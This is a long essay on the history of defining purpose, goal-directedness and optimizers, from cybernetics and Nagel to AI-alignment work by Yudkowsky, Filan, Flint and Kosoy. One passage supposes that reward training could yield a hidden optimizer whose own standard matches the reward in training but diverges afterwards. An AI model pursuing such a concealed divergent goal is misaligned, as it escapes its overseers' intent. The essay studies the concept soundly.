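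Alpha's "Perfect Definition" of polyhedra as the solids that satisfy the formula is useless because it can never fail. Kappa, another pupil in Lakatos's dialogue, points out the opposite danger, that critics can refute anything if they may stretch any word. For example, they can deny that two and two make four because two articles of two pounds each weigh five pounds when packed in a one-pound box. Theta answers that some terms have to stay fixed while critics test the others. For a definition of agency, that means agreeing on at least some agents and non-agents before testing it. Otherwise, a defender could accept every false positive as an agent and deny that any false negative is one, and no case could refute the definition.

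## Purpose defined as feedback: goal-directed behavior from 1943 to 1977

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose meant to cover both animals and machines. They required it to count a target-seeking torpedo as having a purpose of its own, but not a clock or a gun. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

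### The 1943 definition

Teleological explanations, which explain events by their purposes, were out of favour at the time because they seemed to make a later event, the goal, the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to keep the idea of purpose without backward causation. They considered only what an object does to its surroundings and what its surroundings do to it, and reached their definition by narrowing the concept of behaviour in steps.

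- **Behaviour** is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings.
- **Active behaviour** is behaviour for which the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive.
- **Purposeful behaviour** is active behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.
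- **Teleological behaviour** is purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they defend the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary movement. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to their mouth, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order, so purpose, they argue, is a physiological fact and not just an observer's interpretation. A clock does not meet their definition because it moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun does not meet it either, because one can fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works.

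Feedback is negative when the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour. If a torpedo drifts to the left of its target ship, signals from the ship steer it back to the right. The torpedo responds to its present error, not to the future collision, so teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism.

The idea of feedback also led to a hypothesis about the brain. A machine that corrects its errors too strongly overshoots, corrects again and swings further each time. Similarly, when patients with disease of the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum regulates feedback in voluntary movement. This gives the concept of feedback some support beyond how well it classifies clocks and torpedoes.

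The paper is less clear about whether purpose requires feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but then describes purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal to correct the movement. This can be reconciled with the first statement because the snake saw the frog before striking. The other example is a machine set to hit a luminous object but unable to detect light. That machine receives no signals from its goal at any time, and it is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun.

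### Taylor's objections and the reply

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by two of the three authors, and a rejoinder. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones exhibits "behavior" on the 1943 definition, since its relation to its surroundings changes. This refutes only the first step, because a post in a river supplies no energy and so does not count as purposeful. The example is therefore local in Lakatos's sense.

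Taylor's pendulum is a more serious counterexample. If a gust of wind disturbs it, it swings back and eventually comes to rest at its lowest point. In Taylor's paraphrase, negative feedback occurs when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. A pendulum seems to fit that wording, because the further it swings, the harder gravity pulls it back.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They accepted some very simple systems as purposeful, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used a roulette wheel as their example of a machine built to be purposeless. The compass probably would have failed the 1943 test too, since the Earth's magnetic field supplies the force that turns the needle.

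This is concept-stretching, mostly of the naive kind, which relies on resemblance. The needle returns to north when someone turns it, but the account of the cerebellar patient does not apply to the needle, because a needle without its own energy supply cannot swing more and more widely.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had a stronger case when they denied that a machine's purpose is only its designer's. A weapon could pursue victims its designer never meant to harm. *The Things We Do*, a book on feedback control, quotes another of their examples, in which a car chases a man and either a person or a machine steers. The two cars behave alike by their standard, so if one is purposeful, the other is too.

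In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that the reply had removed some difficulties and accepted the complaint that he had offered no account of his own. He then proposed that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, since one could call almost any end state its goal.

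This was not monster-barring, because Taylor was not trying to save the 1943 definition. His own definition excludes the compass and the pendulum, but also the torpedo. To include ordinary human behaviour, he had to use "belief" broadly. Taylor says that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If people can have beliefs they have never thought about, Taylor needs another reason to deny that a torpedo has them.

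### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach a "definite correlation" with or receive signals from. A torpedo that misses a ship is an easier case, because the ship exists and the torpedo was correcting its course towards it.

The cat is a false negative, so the definition has to be loosened to include it. Adding a clause about feedback cannot help, because an extra requirement can only exclude more things.

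The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds that this test can give the cat a goal it does not have and can miss the goal it does have. Scheffler had already noticed that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the owner offers the cat some salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. The cat would not have caught the mouse, although it was waiting to catch one.

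One can exclude the salmon by requiring that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stay the same until it would have caught the mouse, but this doesn't deal with outside interference. Tugby takes an example from Douglas Ehring of a bird of prey that systematically misses its mark and wounds animals instead of killing them. If unusual shadows disorientate the bird, nothing about the bird itself has to change for it to miss, so by this test wounding would be its goal.

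Andrew Woodfield, whose book *Teleology* appeared in 1976, considered adding a condition that no obstacles are present. This condition requires a definition of "obstacle". A list of obstacles would never end, which is the problem with piecemeal exception-barring. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the catch, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. The definition is then safe from counterexamples but empty, like Alpha's "Perfect Definition" of polyhedra.

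Taylor answers that the cat wants a mouse and not cream, but this answer is not available to anyone who hopes to explain purpose without mental terms. Some later defenders of the feedback view held that a goal-directed system contains an internal representation of its goal. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally have one. A thermostat's dial fixes a target temperature even when the heater is broken. It is debatable whether the dial represents anything, but in either case behaviour alone no longer determines the goal.

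Tugby instead explores treating goal-directedness as a real and irreducible property, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. This accommodates the example of the cat by no longer trying to reduce purpose to patterns of movement.

### Plasticity and persistence

Scheffler's immediate target was a successor to the 1943 paper's account, which Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed between 1950 and 1977. This later account replaces feedback with two features of behaviour. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A hunting falcon is both, since it can start from anywhere in a field and changes course when its prey moves.

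Nagel's formal version describes a system by the states of its parts, A, B and C. Suppose the system is in its goal state G, and A changes enough to take it out of G if B and C stay as they are. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, for changes in A within a certain range, B and C change in ways that keep the system in G or bring it back.

Nagel's main example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. Nagel's definition does not mention signals from a goal, desires or any particular mechanism.

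A marble in a bowl also meets this definition. It is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent because it rolls back after a push. Taylor's pendulum and many other things that settle into equilibrium meet the definition too. Nagel would not accept them all as goal-directed, because a concept that applied to nearly every process would no longer distinguish anything.

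### Nagel's independence clause

To exclude counterexamples such as the pendulum, Nagel adopted Sommerhoff's further condition that the variables controlling the system must be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, treats this as a problem that Nagel first took up in 1977. However, Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, cites passages from Nagel's 1961 book that already use the condition against the pendulum.

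For a marble in a round bowl, the relevant variables are how far something has displaced the marble and how strongly it tends to return. Let θ be the angle of the slope where the marble rests, which is zero at the bottom, and let W be the marble's weight. The force pulling it back down the slope is

F = W sin θ

At 10 degrees the force is about 17 per cent of the marble's weight, and at 30 degrees it is half. Nobody can put the marble at 30 degrees without a force pulling it back. The disturbance can't vary freely either, because a finger holding the marble still there has to push along the slope with the same force, ignoring friction. For a given bowl, the laws of motion determine one variable from the other, so the marble fails the condition.

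In a heated room, the corresponding variables are the temperature and the heater's output. No law of nature connects them, so if someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater, the heater can be on or off at 15 degrees. Nagel made the point with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

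Woodfield questioned why these systems should be tested with the connection cut. When a thermostat is working, the heater's output depends on the temperature, and that is how the thermostat controls the room. The independence condition was meant to remove a false positive, but it also wrongly excluded goal-directed systems like this one. In *Teleology Revisited* (1977), Nagel answered that the variables must be independent except for any dependence the system itself creates. The thermostat passes because the wire creates the dependence in the heated room.

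This repair has some merit because it locates goal-directedness in how a system is put together. That fits the fact that a thermostat can break while the room still obeys the laws of physics. If the repair also excluded the marble, it would explain why the marble is different as well as classifying it as expected.

Bedau argues that Nagel's clause doesn't exclude the marble. If the bowl is smashed, the marble can lie anywhere on the table with no force pulling it back. The bowl connects displacement to restoring force just as the thermostat's wire connects temperature to heating. The clause separates the marble from the thermostat only if we treat the bowl as fixed background and the wire as a removable part of the system, and it gives no reason to do so.

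Nagel also accepted, as Suppes notes, that independence is relative to the laws we know. In 1961 he had pointed out that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that later physicists reclassified them. He thought it an open question whether the distinction always has an objective basis. His position implies that a discovery in physics could stop a system from counting as goal-directed, even though nothing about the system had changed.

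The 1943 paper contains a more informative difference, the source of the energy. The marble returns using energy from the push, whereas the heater burns fuel that did not come from the cold draught. The marble is therefore passive and the heated room active. But requiring purposeful behaviour to be active creates its own false negative. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird controls energy that remains outside it, so a vulture soaring in search of food would have no purpose.

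### Critics and defenders since Nagel

Bedau tests six ways of making the independence condition precise, including one that replaces independence with causal complexity. Each fails on a different system.

| Proposed condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Includes a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | Includes a steel pendulum above a magnet |
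| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Excludes goal-directed systems in working order |
| They are independent apart from what the system itself brings about | Includes the marble, because the bowl brings about the dependence |
| The causal link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | Includes a pendulum so elaborate that traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge alters its length |

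Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value, and that complexity of any kind is the wrong thing to look for. If an animal kept its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, the object would move just as the marble does, but its movement would benefit the animal and be part of a goal-directed system. Another example is a person using a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. Bedau proposes value only as a necessary condition, and allows that the condition may be met if someone merely believed the behaviour would be of value.

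This excludes the marble and also shows what would have to change for it to qualify. But it no longer describes purpose in purely physical terms, as Nagel aimed to, and it depends on knowing which things can benefit. Bedau holds that water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs a constant supply of it. He calls this a widely shared view and says that explaining it would require a theory of value, which he does not develop.

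Bedau's series of pendulums also relies throughout on the intuition that adding a magnet or a rubber band cannot give a pendulum a goal. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock, who defend the approach through plasticity and persistence, need not accept this all-or-nothing verdict. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they warn against forcing such questions into a choice between two answers, and in earlier work both had developed the view that goal-directedness comes in degrees. On that view, the marble can have a little of it, because it returns only from places inside the bowl, and a homing missile can have much more, because it can follow a target that turns and climbs. Alex Flint's later definition of an optimizer also covers a ball in a valley.

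This is concept-stretching, but it answers Nagel's worry, because a concept that applies to nearly everything can still distinguish things by degree. It also fits Nagel's theory, in which some systems compensate for a wider range of changes than others. But comparing systems by degree requires a common scale. A deep bowl returns a marble after any push too weak to send it over the rim, and a thermostat with a weak heater can make up for only a few degrees of cold. It isn't obvious how to compare a range of pushes with a range of temperatures, or why the thermostat should rank higher.

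Bedau has another objection to accepting every equilibrium system as goal-directed, and it applies even if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too low. With the dial at 20, it will hold the room at 25 as persistently as a sound thermostat holds it at 20. Judging by its behaviour, its goal is 25. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, as they did for the weapon that pursues the wrong victims, and say that the machine's purpose differs from its owner's. But a diseased kidney that keeps the blood at a harmful concentration has no owner with a different purpose. If that concentration is its goal, it is hard to say in what sense the kidney has failed.

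## Bottle caps, livers and balls in valleys: defining an optimizer by what it brings about

The 1943 definition of purpose and its successors were about how a system corrects its errors. Another approach considers only the result, whatever the mechanism. If the world ends up in a state that ranks high by the standard of some goal and would hardly ever arise by chance, something has probably been optimizing for that goal. In writing on AI risk, the word "optimizer" fills much of the role that "purposeful" had for Rosenblueth and colleagues.

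### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this idea into a number. The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting them:

optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one / number of possible outcomes)

The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one reached, a share of 1/4, so the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have given 3 bits, since each further bit halves the share. A one-in-a-million result has 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) discusses this figure, then asks what "a million random tries" would actually be.

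The question matters because outcomes are rarely equally likely. If we weight them by probability, the measure becomes −log₂ of the chance that something at least as good would have happened by default, so the score depends on the default. One reader of the 2023 review pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To give the two cases different scores, we must already know how likely a taco is in each place when nobody is trying to get one, and the reader thought this was most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

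A high score doesn't prove that an optimizer was at work, either. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore added two conditions. Assuming a goal must improve predictions enough to justify the extra length of stating the goal, and no description without a goal can be better. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, and adding that the coin wants to land heads doesn't improve our predictions.

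### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition of an optimizer that people could apply to a program before running it. Training by reward might produce a controller that searches for actions that score well by its own standard. That standard might agree with the reward during training but lead to unwanted behaviour afterwards, so it would be useful to recognise such a controller from its code.

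In 2018 Filan published counterexamples to a family of definitions. As he later described them in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, these definitions count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled. Filan included Yudkowsky's definition, but it fits the family only loosely, because its formula compares the outcome with a random draw from all outcomes, and such a draw need not resemble the world without the system.

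The first counterexample, which Filan got from Abram Demski, is the lid of a water bottle. The lid keeps in water that would evaporate or spill if the lid were missing or had a hole in it. The definition therefore counts the lid as optimizing for water in the bottle, but Filan regards it as merely a rigid object that some optimizer designed because it wanted the water to stay there.

Filan admitted that the example was not very compelling. Yudkowsky's second condition already excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than any that mentions a goal. Yudkowsky had published this general rule ten years earlier, with coins in mind, so using it to exclude the cap isn't monster-barring.

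But a rule that excludes whatever we can predict mechanically would exclude some of the clearest optimizers. Gradient ascent, for example, repeatedly adjusts a guess in whichever direction increases some function. A programmer can predict every step from the code without mentioning a goal, yet Filan still counts it as optimization because one can see that each step improves the result. Yudkowsky accepted that such a rule makes optimization relative to the observer, noting that a sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as moving parts in a machine.

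### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's second counterexample avoids the appeal to simplicity, because a liver is complicated and hard to describe. If Filan's liver vanished or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given the rest of his body, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make the balance much higher. The definition therefore counts the liver as a very good optimizer of his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

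A bottle cap seems to have no goal at all, but Filan later said that a liver clearly is an optimizer of something, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps to keep the body stable. He objected that the definition assigns the liver the wrong goal. A clause that separates optimizers from other things would exclude the cap, but the liver requires a way to choose among several goals that it does promote.

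Readers proposed several repairs. One reader kept Filan's comparison but took it to show that an object is "downstream from" an optimizer of some quantity if the object's presence greatly raises that quantity. This suits the cap, which people made to keep water in. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no hotels without the crust. The reader added that the object must also come causally after the optimizer, which excludes the crust, and expected further conditions to follow. This is the piecemeal form of exception-barring. It also leaves "optimizer" undefined, and one would need to know what evolution optimizes for before saying that the liver is not downstream from an optimizer of income.

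Another suggestion was to look at the steps between the liver and the bank balance. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting its owner's health, so it is better to call it a health optimizer. But the liver affects health only by changing the blood, and it changes the blood only through particular chemical reactions. This reasoning eventually gives the liver the goal of having exactly the physical effects it has, and every object perfectly achieves a goal defined that way.

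The same reader therefore proposed a penalty for complicated goals, measured against the concepts of whoever is describing the system. Most people would need a lot of new information to follow an account of the liver's chemistry, so for them the penalty favors "health". A medical scientist finds the chemical account nearly as simple and much more accurate. The penalty stops the regress, but what a liver is optimizing for can then depend on how much medicine the describer knows.

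A third repair required an optimizer to sense some part of the world, to have at least two options that affect it, and to link the two so that some quantity tends to rise. The cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account. Filan wanted both verdicts, and the second rests on a fact about livers that is independent of the dispute. The weak point is the word "options", because bubbles in boiling water, which move towards lower pressure, qualify if we are willing to say that they could have gone another way. The reader was content to leave such cases vague.

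Someone else imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on only while nobody unscrews it, but the superintelligent one would stay on under a far wider range of conditions, including deliberate attack. On this view, an optimizer differs from a mere object in how much interference it can withstand. A critic asked how to count the conditions, since a boulder withstands many of them better than a person does.

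Filan thought a good definition would have to refer to a system's internal workings. Alex Flint instead took up the idea of resisting interference.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) changes the thing to be defined. Flint doesn't look for an optimizer that acts on the rest of the world. He considers the whole physical system, including whatever is doing the optimizing and whatever it works on, and defines an optimizing system by three features:

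- **Basin of attraction:** There is a large set of configurations from which the system can start.
- **Target set:** From anywhere in the basin, the system tends to evolve towards a smaller set of configurations.
- **Robustness:** It continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the current guess. Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses keep rising towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 2 while the program is running, the slope becomes 16, the next guess is 1.984, and the guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

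Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and a guess of 0 stays there because the slope is zero. From 30, the program overshoots further at every step. These cases don't refute the definition, because Flint says that every basin has a boundary.

He applies the definition to a range of systems.

| System | Optimizing system? | Flint's reason |
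|---|---|---|
| Builders shut in with materials and a blueprint | Yes | They rebuild a wall that someone removes at night |
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley |
| Tree in fertile ground | Yes | It grows to full size even if someone cuts it at the trunk |
| Billiard balls in motion | No | Moving one ball changes where they come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push it stays in its new orbit |
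| Bottle with a cap | No | The target set is no smaller than the basin |
| The whole universe | No, or extremely weakly | Nearly all its possible configurations are in the target set already |

The first two features of the definition amount to the plasticity that Nagel and others had described, and the third is the persistence they had described. Nagel added his independence clause to exclude the marble in a bowl, but Flint's definition includes the ball in a valley.

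He accepts it because he thinks optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley recovers from a change of position or speed, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can recover from the barrier too, because the robot lifts the ball over. But Flint notes that a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball uphill, while no change that small would redirect a ball on its own. He calls this property retargetability and suspects that it is related to agency.

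The tree is a harder case to accept because nothing in it seems to be aiming at anything. Flint considers whether natural selection directs it, but natural selection only explains why the seed exists and isn't present in the plot of ground where the tree grows. The tree's DNA is there, but each cell has its own copy, and altering a few copies makes little difference. Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and that we expect a central mind only because we think we have one.

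### A trap, a box and ten crabs

Flint gives two reasons for excluding the bottle cap. First, the water ends up in the bottle only from configurations in which it is already there, so the target set is as large as the basin. Second, a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. He says the second reason restates the first.

One critic thought the first reason depended too much on how Flint had drawn the basin. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Eventually every water molecule in the room would hit the cap and pass into the bottle. This bottle fails the definition if the basin is "all the water inside", as Flint drew it, but passes if the basin includes the whole room. So the basin has to include every configuration that leads to the target, whether or not the system started there. Under that rule, the one-way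 cap passes and the ordinary cap still fails.

An example invented for this report makes the difference easy to count. Ten crabs live in a tank that contains a funnel trap. A crab that wanders into the funnel drops into the trap and can't climb out. Each crab is either inside or outside the trap, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and the target is the one with all ten inside. Suppose a crab outside has an even chance of entering on any given day. If all ten start outside, the chance that all ten are in the trap after a week is (127/128)¹⁰, or about 92 per cent. If someone then takes three out, those three will probably wander back in.

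If the ten crabs are in a closed box instead, they are all inside, as they were in the trap, but a crab that someone takes out stays out. The only arrangement that leads to "all inside" is their current one, so basin and target both contain one arrangement and the box fails. Yudkowsky's formula, applied with equal weight to every arrangement, gives both the trap and the box 10 bits, because it depends only on where the crabs end up.

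The trap therefore shows that Flint's definition can settle a case that nobody used to build it, and captures a real difference between bringing a state about and merely preserving it. But Filan called the bottle cap a counterexample for a different reason, which was that a cap is a rigid object and any goal belongs to its designer. The trap is also a rigid object. It detects nothing and makes no choices, and the crabs' own movements bring about the result. If Filan's reason for rejecting the cap is good, it applies equally to the trap, and Flint's definition excludes the cap for some other reason.

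Flint can answer that he never called the trap an optimizer, since the optimizing system is the trap and the crabs together. That answer is consistent, but it makes the verdict less informative. Basin size doesn't help to grade such systems either. A hundred crabs in the tank would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements and still only one target, but the trap would be no more sophisticated. One of Flint's readers made the same point about a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The program seems to become a more powerful optimizer whenever someone gives the variable more digits.

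### Dissolving the question about the liver

Flint treats the liver differently from both the cap and the ball. He considers a person trying to make money, together with the rest of the economy. This is an optimizing system, because the person can overcome a fair range of obstacles and their bank balance tends to rise. The liver is a necessary part of the system. But Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, and that neither question has an answer. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer here and asking only about the whole system.

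This is a local form of surrender, because it gives up the claim that the parts of the world can always be sorted into optimizers and other things. Flint has a positive reason to give it up, since the tree does not divide cleanly this way. For the liver, though, the move seems too strong. Filan had asked whether the liver optimizes its owner's income, and he thought the answer was plainly no, but if the question has no answer, "no" is as mistaken as "yes".

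Judging only whole systems also makes the definition less useful for Filan's original purpose, because someone inspecting a program wants to know about the program, not the program plus the rest of the world. One reader of Flint's essay tried to extend the definition to parts by proposing that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's target. The reader noticed that accounting software would qualify, since adding it to an office with an accountant creates an optimizing system for correct accounts. The liver also qualifies, because giving a working one to a person who has lost theirs creates a system that tends towards a higher bank balance. Extending the definition to parts therefore brings back Filan's counterexample.

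### Which variables, and which targets?

Flint's verdict on the satellite changes during the essay. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. Later he compares his definition with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, and gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states into which a system settles. In his terms, all the states in the loop belong to the target set. The first verdict is right if only gravity acts on the satellite, since nothing then brings it back to its old orbit.

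The critic who proposed the one-way cap found two other targets for the same satellite. Air resistance gradually slows it, so from a wide range of orbits it tends to end up as wreckage on the ground. If it has rockets that correct its course, it tends to stay in the chosen orbit, and drag is the disturbance. The target can be changed for the billiard balls too. After a push, they don't return to any particular resting position, but they do come to rest again, and "all the balls at rest" is a small set compared with all the ways in which they can be moving. Whether something is an optimizing system therefore depends on the target someone has in mind, and Flint's definition restricts only the target's size.

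Even the size of the target depends on how the system is described. Flint requires the system to be physically closed and described by the arrangement of its atoms. Another reader objected that no closed system can then have a target smaller than its basin, because entropy, which reflects the number of ways to arrange the atoms, doesn't decrease. A fungal spore sealed in a chamber with soil and air grows into a mushroom, but there are then more ways to arrange the atoms in the chamber than there were at the start. The ball in the valley has the same problem. Many starting positions lead to one final position, but the ball's motion turns into heat in the ground, so the number of possible arrangements of all the atoms doesn't go down.

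This is a counterexample to Flint's account of his own examples, and it shows which assumption to give up. The target is smaller than the basin only if one counts some variables, such as where the ball is or whether a crab is in the trap, and ignores others, or if one lets energy in and heat out, since an open system can lose entropy. Flint mentions an external power supply, but to answer a different objection, that every closed system eventually runs down.

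The definition also produces false negatives. A program can find the lowest point of a simple curve by deriving the formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero. It makes no successive guesses, so it doesn't move from a basin to a target as the square-root program does, yet it solves the same sort of problem. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they will try to go faster. Flint had noticed the same problem with the bank balance, which has no upper limit.

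Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states, so that an optimizing system is one that keeps moving up the ranking. Flint replied that every system would then qualify, because one can always find a ranking that the system happens to move up. Requiring the ranking to be short or simple might help, but he found this "quite dicey".

### Accepting attractors

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed the essay and found its third feature redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will by definition still go to the target. Without the third feature, the definition is the standard notion of an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points. Flint himself had said that his definition was very close to this notion.

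Kosoy thought the definition left out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing which one it is in, whereas an attractor belongs to one set of dynamics. Without that distinction, a theory of the risks from optimization would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although these need quite different remedies. This objection is based on what people want to use the definition for, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about balls or trees.

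Flint conceded much of this. When a reader asked whether adding a big black hole to a galaxy creates an optimizing system, he said it does and compared it to a ball rolling downhill. He added that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency, makes the same concession. *Defining optimization*, a page on its wiki, says that most definitions will count any path into an attractor as optimization, even though people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. The group tends to "bite this bullet" and accept that attractors are optimizers, with agents as the more interesting kind. Alex Altair says in *About this wiki* that he wrote the pages himself and that other members may disagree.

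Dovetail's stretching of the concept is mainly theoretical in Lakatos's sense, because the mathematics of attractors already applies to balls and trees. The stretching is limited, since on the same page Dovetail still holds that a bottle cap would not normally count as an optimizer, nor would a capped bottle that is just sitting there. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose path goes up a given ranking of states, and a bottle at rest does not move up any ranking. Dovetail reserves "optimizer" for cases where one can trace the optimization to a particular region of the system.

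Adopting this policy means giving up the hope that "optimizer" will separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. Dovetail considers agents especially dangerous because they are "trying" to bring about a change, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. This moves the original difficulty into the word "trying", where Taylor found it in 1950.

### The Go player and the master

The bottle cap and the liver are false positives. Years later Filan noticed that he could also produce a false negative by adapting an argument about moral responsibility. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases to refute the principle, which many people find obvious, that we are responsible for an action only if we could have done otherwise. In Filan's version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided against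 it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible for it.

Filan's optimizer is a fairly good Go player who considers possible moves, imagines what would follow and picks the ones that make winning more likely. Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, stands unnoticed behind the player and will take over if the player starts to make terrible moves or dies. If the player would win 80 per cent of such games and Shin 99 per cent, removing or scrambling the player raises the chance of victory. By the definition Filan is attacking, the player therefore isn't optimizing to win, and even seems to be optimizing to lose.

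Yudkowsky's formula gives different answers for the same thinking by the player, depending on the baseline. If one counts "win" and "lose" as two outcomes, a win is worth 1 bit. If the baseline is what would happen without the player, a win is worth −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits, because Shin would almost certainly have won anyway.

Filan believed that Flint's definition handles the case well, at least against a weaker opponent, since the game tends towards a win from many positions. But the definition applies to everyone in the room taken together. With Shin standing by, the game would tend towards a win even if the player chose moves at random, so the definition doesn't show that the player is optimizing, and it can't if questions about the parts of a system have no general answer.

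One reply to Filan challenged the verdict that the player is optimizing to win. If the player only wants their side to win, then not letting Shin play is a mistake, and it is fair to mark them down for it. But they may be optimizing very well for something else, such as winning by their own efforts or having fun. The replier recognized that this reasoning lets us describe anyone as a superb optimizer for doing exactly what they do. To prevent this, the replier allowed only simple goals, using mathematics from Kosoy.

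*PreDCA* summarises a talk in which Kosoy sets out such a criterion, as part of a plan for an AI system that would work out what its user wants and help them get it. Let π be a policy, a rule that determines what a system does in every situation, and let U be a possible goal that scores policies by their results. K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The criterion makes

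probability that the system has goal U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy scores at least as well on U as the system's own)

This fraction is easier to read as a logarithm. The negative logarithm of the probability in the denominator is Yudkowsky's measure, applied to policies instead of outcomes. Subtracting K(U) gives a measure of how well the goal explains the behaviour, with a penalty for the length of the goal's description.

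Suppose "win at Go" takes 20 bits to state, and only one random policy in 2⁶⁰ plays as well as a given player. That goal scores 60 − 20 = 40. "Make exactly these moves" might take 300 bits and match one random policy in 2²⁹⁰, which gives 290 − 300 = −10. The simple goal is therefore 2⁵⁰ times as probable as the list of moves. A table that is "really good at being the exact table it is" also scores low, because stating that goal requires a complete description of the table.

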